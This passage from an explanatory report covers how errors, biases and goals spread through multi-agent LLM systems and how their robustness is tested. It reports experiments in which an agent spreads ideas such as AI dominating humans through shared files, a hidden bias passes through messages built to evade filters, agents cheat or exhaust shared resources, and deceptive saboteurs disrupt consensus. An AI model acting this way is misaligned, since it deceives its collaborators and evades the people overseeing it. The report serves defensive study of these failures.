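Some differences between paired runs are noise, so a few pairs should consist of two clean runs. Whoever scores the outputs should not know which run contains the error. The number of pairs also matters. When Yu and colleagues estimated how strongly each agent responded to errors, the uncertainty at 100 measurements was about a fifth of that at five, and another 50 measurements reduced it only slightly.

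The effect of a false fact can depend heavily on where it is injected. In one study, a false fact in the input that the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while giving it to only one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points. Much of the larger drop may not be a cascade, since several agents read the false fact directly and could fail without influencing each other. An experiment that injects errors only into the task description can't separate this direct effect from the spread of errors between agents.

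### The simplest model of an outbreak

The simplest model comes from epidemiology. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents to which each affected agent passes the error. If an agent's output reaches c new agents and each repeats the error with probability p, then

R = cp.

With three readers and a probability of 0.25, R is 0.75. The first agent affects 0.75 others on average, they affect 0.75² more, and so on. The average outbreak therefore reaches

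1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 agents,

including the first. If the probability rises to 0.4, R is 1.2, and on average the error grows by 20% at each step until it runs out of new agents.

Even with an R of 1.2, many outbreaks die early by chance. In 22% of outbreaks, all three of the first agent's readers ignore the error, and about 56% eventually die out without growing large. Five test injections would all die out about 5% of the time, so a few runs in which the error died out are weak evidence that R is below 1.

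The model assumes that each exposure has the same independent chance of success. Two exposures, each with a 0.25 chance, would then affect an agent 44% of the time. But *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, in which the first exposures have little effect and later ones have much more. The study also found that beliefs spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's contacts tend to be connected to each other. The simple model predicts the opposite, because many messages in such networks go to agents that the error has already reached.

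Loops cause a related problem. An agent can receive its own mistake back from another agent and treat it as independent confirmation. The model doesn't capture this because it counts only new agents.

The model also leaves out correction, which can stop an outbreak even when R starts above 1. The timing of correction probably matters, because in the same study of beliefs, removing an established belief was harder than preventing it. A check near the source may therefore achieve more than the same check at the end.

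### Predicting the group from its members

A single value of p can't describe a team in which a careful reviewer and a careless writer respond differently to the same mistake. Yu and colleagues' method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), measures each agent's response separately and then combines them along the topology.

A language model first scores how far each agent's input and output differ between the clean and altered runs. It gives four scores from 0 to 1, for factual errors, hallucination (unsupported content), faithfulness to sources and irrelevance. REPA then fits two tables of numbers for each agent:

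**x**_in = A**f** and **x**_out = M**x**_in.

Here **f** lists the differences that come from the injected error and from the agents whose work this agent reads. The table A describes how these differences combine in the agent's input, and the table M describes how much of the difference in the input remains in the output. The researchers fit A and M to paired runs by regression, allowing no negative entries.

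Suppose there is only one kind of error, and a researcher agent receives a difference of 0.8 and passes on half of it, or 0.4. Two analysts read its work. One passes on 60% of the difference (0.24), and the other passes on 20% (0.08). The difference in an editor's input is the average of the two, 0.16, and the editor passes on 90% of that, so the predicted difference in the final answer is 0.144. The same calculation works for loops, because REPA treats each round of feedback as a new step with its own agents.

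For a new question, REPA needs only the size of the error at its source and the order in which the agents act. Yu and colleagues compared its predictions with those of a regression that predicts the final answer from the injected error alone.

| Model | Rank correlation, REPA | Rank correlation, direct regression | Average error, REPA | Average error, direct regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
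| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

REPA is much better at ranking which conditions are most vulnerable, but only slightly better at predicting how large the effect will be. An average error of 0.22 to 0.24 is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same pattern appears on ErrPropBench-10, the researchers' benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten settings, from DNA to the Roman Empire. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. For photosynthesis, REPA ranked conditions well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its average error was 0.39. An operator could use REPA to decide which workflow to test first, but not to estimate how often that workflow will fail.

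The accuracy figures may also be too high, because the language model that scored the differences was given information about the injected error, along with an instruction to ignore it. The comparison with direct regression is more reliable, since both methods used the same scores. All the tests used Qwen models in fixed workflows, so it's unclear how well REPA would work for teams that combine different models or for agents that choose whom to contact.

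### When later agents repair errors

Errors do not always grow as they pass from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on questions about ten subjects. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. The researchers split the answers into single factual claims and matched each claim to its closest counterpart in the next agent's answer.

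| What happened to the claim | Share of transitions |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error survived | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Agents corrected errors almost five times as often as they amplified them. Over three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that later agents filter out hallucinations but also lose some correct detail.

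But the main result doesn't separate the effect of an agent's position from the effect of its model. GPT-5.3's average score matches the first position's to six decimal places, and Llama-3-70B's matches the third's. The main runs therefore seem to have always started with GPT-5.3 and, in chains of three, ended with Llama. If Llama scores lower wherever it is placed, the score would fall along the chain even if no agent repaired anything.

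The researchers also tried all six orders of the three models, which helps to separate the explanations.

| Last model in the chain | Final hallucination score | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.263 to 0.271 | 0.769 to 0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 to 0.304 | 0.776 to 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 to 0.338 | 0.789 to 0.791 |

GPT-5.3's score fell by about 20%, from about 0.42 when it went first to about 0.33 when it went last, compared with a 36% fall in the headline result. Its accuracy hardly changed. So later agents probably do repair errors, but the choice of the last model explains much of the apparent improvement.

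A true but unusual detail can raise an answer's hallucination score, because one part of the score treats a claim as unsupported if no reference fact resembles it closely enough. This may be why the chains ending in GPT-5.3 had both the highest accuracy and the highest hallucination scores.

These were also errors that the models made themselves, which are more realistic than injected errors but have no clean run to compare them with. The design included chains of five and seven agents, but the reported results stop at three, so they don't show whether repair continues in longer chains.

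### Finding the cause of a failed run

When a real run fails, the investigator doesn't know what the error was or where it entered. A taxonomy of failures gives them a list of things to look for. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) identifies 14 types of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. A label like "inadequate checking" describes what went wrong but doesn't identify the agent that introduced the error.

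*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for that second task, built from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%. The models tested are now old, so current ones may well do better.

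One reason the task is hard is that the agent with the worst output is often not the one at fault. Yu and colleagues adapted REPA to deal with this by subtracting the deterioration that an agent's sources explain. Suppose a reviewer's work deteriorated by 0.8 and the writer's by 0.9, and earlier runs show that the reviewer usually inherits 80% of the writer's deterioration. The reviewer's unexplained part is

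0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08,

while the writer, who depends on nobody, keeps the full 0.9. The investigator should therefore start with the writer.

When the researchers disabled the first agent, this approach found the source 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most. The false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 5%. We can't compare the 77% with Zhang and colleagues' 53.5%, because the disabled agent wrote only a placeholder, which is much easier to spot than a plausible false sentence. The method also needs a fault-free run of the same task for comparison.

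Yu and colleagues then tested whether finding the source helped. They disabled some agents in each team and let each method choose one agent to restore to its original instructions. Restoring REPA's choice raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of an intact team. This test is more useful than matching a human's label because it measures whether fixing the suspected agent improves the team's accuracy.

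### Comparing topologies and checks

No topology is safest against every error. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) injected a bias into one agent at a time and measured how far the group's decisions diverged. Biasing the central agent made the decisions of the agents around it diverge by about 27% and its own later decisions by 22%, far more than biasing an agent at the edge. The bias spread less in densely connected groups. Closing a chain into a cycle, so that the first agent could reconsider after hearing from the last, also reduced the final divergence.

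Dense connections seem less helpful when the error comes from outside. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B agents with a false fact in the shared input. Accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages widely, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback. A plausible explanation is that many connections let sound agents outweigh a single bad one, but offer no protection when nearly all the agents start from the same mistake.

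In *Corrupting Ties*, a bias injected after the agents had made a decision affected the biased agent's next decision less than one injected at the start, particularly in fully connected groups. The researchers suggest that an agent's record of earlier decisions anchors it.

Checks seem to work better when they bring in new evidence than when they only add another opinion. Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to a single agent selected by REPA. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over the same team without documents and used 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used many more tokens. Compared with giving them to one agent, it was only 2 points more accurate with Qwen3.5-9B and 4 points less accurate with Qwen3.5-122B, though it had a larger advantage with Qwen2.5-14B. These tests used clean inputs, so they show that evidence corrects the agents'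 own mistakes but don't show whether it stops an injected error.

Jamshidi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Answers based on retrieved documents had a factual accuracy of 0.815, compared with 0.769 for the chain of three agents, although the chain had a lower hallucination score. In the sales example, giving the reviewer the original report would probably help more than adding a second reviewer who reads only the forecast.

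### When goals and opinions spread

Agents can also pass on goals and opinions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent an idea and a drive to share it, then measured how many others adopted it. In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. An agent counted as having adopted the idea only if its own notes clearly advocated it at the end.

Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Concern for whales, a harmless idea, spread among Haiku agents as well. When the first agent could contact only one other agent, few of the rest adopted either kind of idea.

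A second setting tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs and then lost their conversation, so an idea could survive only in their files. Following every agent that adopted the idea would soon have required too many runs, so the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each step and divided them among the newest adopters. This let them estimate the probability of transmission at each step.

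For instructions to carry out a particular action, that probability dropped slightly at first and then stayed roughly constant, with later converts passing the instruction on in about half of their meetings. Under the simple model, the instruction would keep spreading if each convert met more than two new agents. But the researchers had optimised the messages for the models they tested, and most of the agents had nothing else to do, so this rate is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

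The method also distinguished between carriers that failed to share the instruction and listeners that refused it. If a convert kept the instruction in an ordinary file, transmission succeeded 17% of the time, and in 68% of meetings it failed because the carrier didn't share the instruction. If the instruction was in a file that the software loads at the start of each session, transmission succeeded 55% of the time. Operators can therefore reduce the risk by controlling which files agents may edit.

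The original idea can be lost even when the transmission rate is high. In one chain, an idea about American dominance turned into one about the agents' dependence on Linux servers, while messages kept spreading. Researchers should score the content at each step as well as whether something was passed on.

The spread was easy to stop in these experiments. Agents were almost immune when their instructions included a short warning about self-spreading ideas, even after the researchers optimised messages against the warning. Some warned agents persuaded others that had adopted the idea to remove it from their files. Having a task also helped, mainly because carriers working on one did not pass the idea on. In a simulated social network, the ideas failed to spread through posts alone, and the researchers achieved moderate spread only by adding conventional malware.

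Anderson suggests that this finding may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and spread in real groups. He also thinks AI companies still seem to underestimate the risk of many agents becoming misaligned together. The protection also varies between models in ways that general ability doesn't predict. In the paired meetings, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune.

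### A bias that no message mentions

Warnings and filters work only when there is something to recognise. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied a bias that spreads through messages that appear unrelated to it. The researchers gave the first of six Qwen2.5-7B agents a hidden preference for an animal, let the agents talk in a chain, and then asked each one for its favourite animal. They excluded the few conversations that named the preferred animal.

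The bias weakened with distance but did not disappear. When the target was the lion, the first agent named it on average 427 times as often as an agent with no prior conversation, and the sixth named it 3.1 times as often. Most of the first agent's increase came from the cue itself, but conversations built around random cues also changed the answers. Compared with those controls, the first agent named the target about 20 times as often and the sixth about twice as often. The sixth agent differed significantly from the controls for only three of the ten animals.

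The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In chains of three agents, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions was 0.4 to 1 percentage point lower with cues chosen to make agents less truthful than with cues chosen to make them more truthful. An openly harmful instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 points from the model's normal level.

Weckbecker and colleagues argue that filters would miss this kind of bias because no message mentions it. This is plausible, and Anderson agrees that the bias would be much harder to filter, but the experiments did not include a filter. The associations also differ between models, so a group that mixes models may be harder to bias this way. The tests used small models that are now old, so the risk for current agents is uncertain.

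Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether behaviour has spread. Anderson points out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were unlikely to find their message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted misbehaving agents as well as influencing them. Researchers could separate the two effects by running matched agents with and without access to such a board in a closed environment.

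## Measuring correlated failure among similar agents

Agents can also make the same mistake without passing it to one another. Copies of one model have the same weights, so when they also have the same prompt and situation, little makes them act differently. Anthropic calls such agents "low variance". Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same branch name, several agents in a fiction workshop titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When a group had to make something impressive, more than half of the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler. Those with similar projects had similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

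Unlike matching titles, matching demands on a shared resource are harmful. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Similarity may not fully explain this, because an agent that sends more requests gains at the others' expense whatever model it runs on. Repeating the test with a mixture of models would show how much similarity contributed.

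### What extra votes are worth

Operators often give several agents the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose five agents are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

0.8⁵ + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 10(0.8³)(0.2²) = 0.94.

If the agents always agree, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as one agent. If they share one answer half the time and answer independently otherwise, the vote is right about 87% of the time. Adding more agents could raise this to at most 90%, because half the time the group would still be only as accurate as one agent.

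The ceiling depends on the kind of correlation as well as the amount. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a vote among a very large number of members is wrong exactly as often as a shared cause lowers each member's chance of being right below one half. The two groups in this table have the same average accuracy (80%) and the same correlation between members' errors (0.14).

| How often each agent is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
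|---|---|---|
| 95% on half the questions, 65% on the other half | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| 85% on nine-tenths of the questions, 35% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

In the top row, the questions are difficult, but with enough votes the majority gets them right. In the bottom row, the agents tend to make the same mistake, so adding more copies only makes a wrong majority more likely.

### Measuring shared errors

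The basic measurement compares how often two agents are both wrong with what their accuracy alone predicts. If each is wrong 20% of the time, independent agents would both be wrong on 4% of questions. Agents that share an answer half the time are both wrong on 12%. With error rates p₁ and p₂, the correlation is

ρ = [P(both wrong) − p₁p₂] / √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

which here is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. The design effect that discounts agents within one run also discounts votes, so these five agents are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent votes. No number of them would be worth more than 1/ρ, or two.

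This correlation shows whether agents fail on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. To measure that, researchers count how often two agents' answers match on the questions both got wrong. With four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time, but some wrong options are more tempting than others, which raises the matching rate for any pair of agents. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore estimates the baseline for each pair from how often other models' wrong answers match on the same questions. This is better for finding unusually similar pairs, but it subtracts matches caused by misconceptions that all models share, which an operator would still want to know about.

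A third measure, the variance between runs, needs only a count of how many agents failed in each run. If a share p of N agents fails on average, the variance of that share is

p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N,

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. For 50 agents with a 20% failure rate, the standard deviation is 5.7 percentage points if they fail independently and 28.6 points if ρ is 0.5. An average of 20% could mean that about ten agents fail in every run, or that all 50 fail in one run out of five. The runs need to cover many tasks, because copies that always fail on one task produce no variance when the researcher repeats it.

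*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows how an acceptable average can hide this problem. Four agents that could not communicate each chose whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best when about a third took part. Each prompt contained an irrelevant identification number. The models behaved as if they had scaled this number to between 0 and 1 and taken part if the result was below a third.

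When each agent had its own random number, the group did about as well as if the agents had chosen randomly. When all four agents received the same number, the average participation rate stayed the same, but 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous. If the agents had chosen independently, about 20% of groups would have been unanimous.

### How alike models' errors are

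Different models also make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Among the 349 models, sharing a developer was associated with 7 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing an architecture with 8. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers.

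More recent papers also find correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites earlier research that found correlations of usually 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

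Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how such correlations affect a vote. Nine models from seven families judged how the two sentences in each pair were related, using pairs from three datasets. The table also includes the 15-model vote on Colombian law.

| Test | Models voting | Accuracy of the vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
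| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

A panel's vote can be less accurate than its best member just because the other members are weaker, and an operator may not know in advance which model is best. Kohli therefore simulated a panel of independent judges with the same error rates, allowing for the difficulty of each item. On MNLI, the simulated panel's vote was right about 94% of the time, 22 points more than the real panel's. The real judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

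The correct answer in these tests was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the errors may be defensible. Such items can't explain the whole shortfall, because Kohli estimates that human annotators provide 5.8 effective votes on the same dataset.

Repeated runs of a single model can be even less useful as a check. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote of three Gemini runs scored 77.4%, slightly below the 78.5% of one ordinary call.

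Reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a mathematics test, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 0.30 to 0.49 with reasoning. It rose in all ten comparisons. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which most attempts failed, from 37% to 14% on average. On the mathematics test, voting corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning.

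### Shared tendencies and conformity

Errors that match before agents talk come from what the agents have in common. During a discussion, errors can also come to match because agents conform to the majority's answer. The final vote alone doesn't show whether matching errors came from shared traits or conformity.

In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, for example, four agents had to pool their evidence to choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known to only one agent each outweighed them. Over 400 runs per model, only the Mythos 5 groups beat the 50% expected from random guessing. The other models' groups scored 17% to 36%, but agents that just voted on the shared facts, without any discussion, would also have scored below 50%.

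Recording each agent's answer before the discussion helps to separate the two causes. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) did this for 15 models on 65 similar tasks in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Before discussion, agents were right only 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. Discussion raised the average to 30%, still far below the 81% that single agents reached when given all the facts.

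The main problem was that agents never mentioned decisive facts. On a subset of the tasks, making every agent disclose everything in the first round raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 4% to 93%. Conformity may still have contributed, since some agents endorsed the apparent favourite before the facts were shared.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured conformity more directly. In each round they recorded an agent's public statement and also asked for its answer in a separate query, which told the agent that nobody would see the reply. They estimated three rates:

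- c, how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer
- a, how often an agent that does so also switches to that answer in private
- γ, how much more often agents that see dissent switch to the right answer than to the wrong one

In their mathematical model, a small correct minority is multiplied each round by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ,

so it grows only if c is below γ / (γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the minority can win only when agents withhold dissent less than about 55% of the time.

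Real groups roughly followed this prediction. On three of the four benchmarks, groups gained less from discussion the further withholding rose above their threshold. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to withhold every time, the gain from discussion almost disappeared.

Reasoning models hid disagreement less often, but they switched to the majority's answer in private more often and mostly shared evidence for their own choice. Turning reasoning off made discussion more useful. The private answers are also model outputs, so they may not show what the model would otherwise have done.

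### Mixing models

The usual remedy is to make the agents less alike, most often by using different models. The best evidence for this comes from having models vote without discussion. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write 12 solutions to each problem, then compared the majority answer with the answer favoured by a panel of four models from different developers. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the majority answer was right 36.7% of the time and the panel's choice was right 56.7% of the time. On graduate science questions, the panel's gain was only 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

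Voting can't correct a mistake that every member makes. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 14% of a broad set of questions with up to ten options, 3% of the science questions and none of those mathematics problems. Overlapping training data is a plausible cause of these shared mistakes, but the experiments didn't test what caused them.

Results are less encouraging when mixed groups debate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams did worse than the better of the two corresponding single-model teams in six of eight comparisons. On one mathematics test, a team of Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7%, while a team of only Qwen agents scored 58.8%. Llama and Ministral agents were the exception, scoring 62.0% as a mixed team but 39.3% and 20.7% in their single-model teams. The models were small, but the results suggest that a weak partner can lower accuracy more than its independence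 raises it. Mixing models also doesn't remove conformity. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) found that debate made answers less varied than voting did, even when the agents came from different model families.

Models that seem different may still fail together. Across 38 models, Tieman and Markou found that differences in the meaning of models' open-ended answers did not predict more independent errors. A measure based on how well one model's text helps compress another's predicted them modestly, with a correlation of −0.22. Ezaki and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice for 91% to 95% of identification numbers, against 53% expected by chance. Operators should therefore measure shared errors on their own task before relying on a mixture of models.

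The mixture can also be uneven. If five of seven voters come from one model family, they decide the vote whenever they all agree. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each family one vote, which helps only if families differ in size and each is right more than half the time.

The case for using a different model is stronger for monitors. Anderson points out that one feature of a shared environment, such as a codebase that many agents read, could make all of them misbehave at once. The same feature might affect a monitor running on the same model as the agents, so he recommends using a monitor from another model family.

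### Mixing prompts and information

Changing prompts is easier than changing models, but its effects are less predictable. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, gave eight voting agents different personas and raised their accuracy on school mathematics from 90.5% to 93.7%. In Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks, assigning one agent in four to dissent raised accuracy from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1 groups but cut it from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups.

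In the participation experiment, telling agents to choose randomly and independently only partly solved the problem, since 61% and 69% of groups with a shared number were still unanimous. Giving each agent its own random number, labelled as a random seed, worked much better, and all 768 answers followed the number exactly.

Giving agents different information can also keep them from all making the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), the same researchers had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two roads each day. When agents received a tip naming the road that had been emptier the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes, close to the best possible average of 60. Adding a warning that other drivers might follow the tip sent about 96% of agents down the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. An agent on that road could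 have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but few did. Groups of 20 people who received the same warning split almost evenly between the roads.

Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, trips took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all warned. Agents that weren't warned saw the previous day's travel times. The best number of agents to warn depends on how strongly the model reacts, so an operator would have to find it again after changing models.

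Giving agents different information creates the hidden-profile problem when they must reach one decision, because the group then has to work to pool what its members know. Li and colleagues had each agent share one or two facts and a reason to doubt the leading option over two rounds, then weigh the evidence before voting. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 4% to 80%. Unstructured discussion can be inefficient as well as unreliable. On the mathematics test in *The Cost of Consensus*, debates in mixed teams used 2.2 to 3 times as many tokens as having each agent correct its own work.

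## Stress-testing with faulty, deceptive and conflicting agents

A group of agents that copes with accidental errors may still fail when one member lies to it or pursues a different goal. Researchers test for this by putting such agents in the group and measuring how much its performance drops.

### Designing a robustness test

The researcher first states the conditions the system must meet. For example, a team of coding agents must never merge a planted security flaw (a safety condition), and it must still finish the program (a liveness condition). These conditions need separate scores because a team that rejects every change would meet the first but fail the second.

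The researcher then chooses what kind of bad agent to insert, how many, and where.

| Bad agent | How to create it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Stop it from responding | Whether others can take over its work |
| Faulty | Insert errors into its messages, or rewrite its prompt so that it makes them | Whether others notice mistakes |
| Deceptive | Tell it to mislead the others while seeming cooperative | Whether others check what they hear |
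| Conflicting | Give it a legitimate goal that clashes with another agent's | Whether agents negotiate or ask a human |

Stress tests should use several levels of fault severity, because the most severe faults are not always the most harmful. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) controlled the share of faulty lines in each corrupted message. When that share rose from 40% to 60%, three of the six teams wrote better code, apparently because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections.

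The results form a degradation curve, which shows performance at each level of severity or number of bad agents. A single point can't show whether performance declines gradually or collapses as soon as one agent turns bad.

The last step is to measure recovery. If a defence raises the score, the share of the loss it recovers is

(score with defence − score under attack) / (normal score − score under attack).

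One of Huang and colleagues' coding teams solved 76.2% of its problems normally and 43.3% with a faulty coder. The researchers then told every agent to challenge the others' work and added an inspector that corrected messages. This raised the score to 75.0%, recovering 96% of the 32.9-point loss. The defended team scored 76.8% without a faulty agent, so the defence did not reduce accuracy, though inspecting every message takes extra computation. A fuller test would remove the faulty agent halfway through a run, because the others may go on using false information it left in files or memory.

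### How many traitors can a group tolerate?

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) is a classical benchmark in distributed computing for handling faulty or deceptive agents. Generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors, who can do anything, including telling different generals different things. Without signed messages, agreement despite f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals in total, so tolerating one traitor requires four generals.

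To see why three are not enough, suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant 2 says it heard "retreat". Either the commander sent two different orders or lieutenant 2 is lying, and lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Each lieutenant has to obey the order it received in case the commander is loyal, so a disloyal commander can make one attack and the other retreat.

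With three lieutenants, each can follow the majority of the three versions of the order it has heard. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two true versions each. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they reach the same decision. They need a default, such as retreating, for cases without a majority.

Lamport and colleagues also showed that unforgeable signed messages make agreement possible with any number of traitors. A signature verifies who sent a message, but the message can still be false.

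### Why language models strain the bound

The theorem guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, provided that loyal members follow it exactly. Groups of language models often fail to agree even where the theorem shows that agreement is possible. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, asked 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, while saboteurs tried to prevent agreement. The table combines their results for three limits on the number of rounds, with 30 runs per row.

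| Saboteurs | Total agents | Within the 3f + 1 bound | Honest agents agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | Yes | 80% |
| 2 | 17 | Yes | 43% |
| 6 | 21 | Yes | 0% |
| 9 | 24 | No | 3% |

Every agent had to send the same number to everyone, so the saboteurs couldn't send different numbers to different agents, which is the tactic the bound relies on. If the honest agents had all chosen the median of everyone's numbers, they would have agreed after one round.

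Anand and Pappas then added a filter that removed the highest and lowest numbers before the honest agents saw them. Nearly every group agreed, including groups beyond the bound. But these saboteurs always pushed towards the extremes, and Anand and Pappas note that one that chose numbers within the honest range could evade the filter. The filter also raised agreement from 60% to 100% when there were no saboteurs (ten runs with the filter and ten without), so part of its benefit probably comes from showing the agents a narrower range of numbers.

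In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran a similar game with Qwen3 models. Even without saboteurs, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, meaning that all agents settled on a number that one of them had started with. With saboteurs, groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result.

The game's rules may exaggerate the damage. A run ended early only if two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, so with four saboteurs among 12 agents, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop. The honest agents were also told in their prompt that all agents had to propose the same number to win, which a saboteur can always prevent.

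Correlated faults create a different problem, because the theorem requires a limit on how many members are faulty at once. Suppose seven agents are each faulty 5% of the time. If their faults are independent, more than two are faulty only 0.4% of the time, but if they are copies that all fail in the same situations, all seven are faulty 5% of the time.

Faulty agents can also mislead honest ones into spreading a false answer. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents discuss competition mathematics problems with three saboteurs that gave wrong answers and claimed complete confidence. The honest agents were right every time before the discussion, but their accuracy fell to 10% when the group weighted answers by self-reported confidence. It fell only to 93% when each agent judged the answers itself and could discard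 up to three that it rated below its own.

Three saboteurs among seven agents is more than the bound allows, but unlike the generals, these agents could check an answer on its merits. Even so, a majority vote before the discussion would have been right every time, so the discussion did only harm. Discussion was more useful in another mathematics test, where some honest agents ran on a weaker model. Lee and colleagues' method raised those agents' accuracy from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, depending on the topology. The saboteurs in these tests only replayed a weaker model's answers, so the results don't show how well the method resists an agent that adapts its arguments.

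### Faulty agents under different topologies

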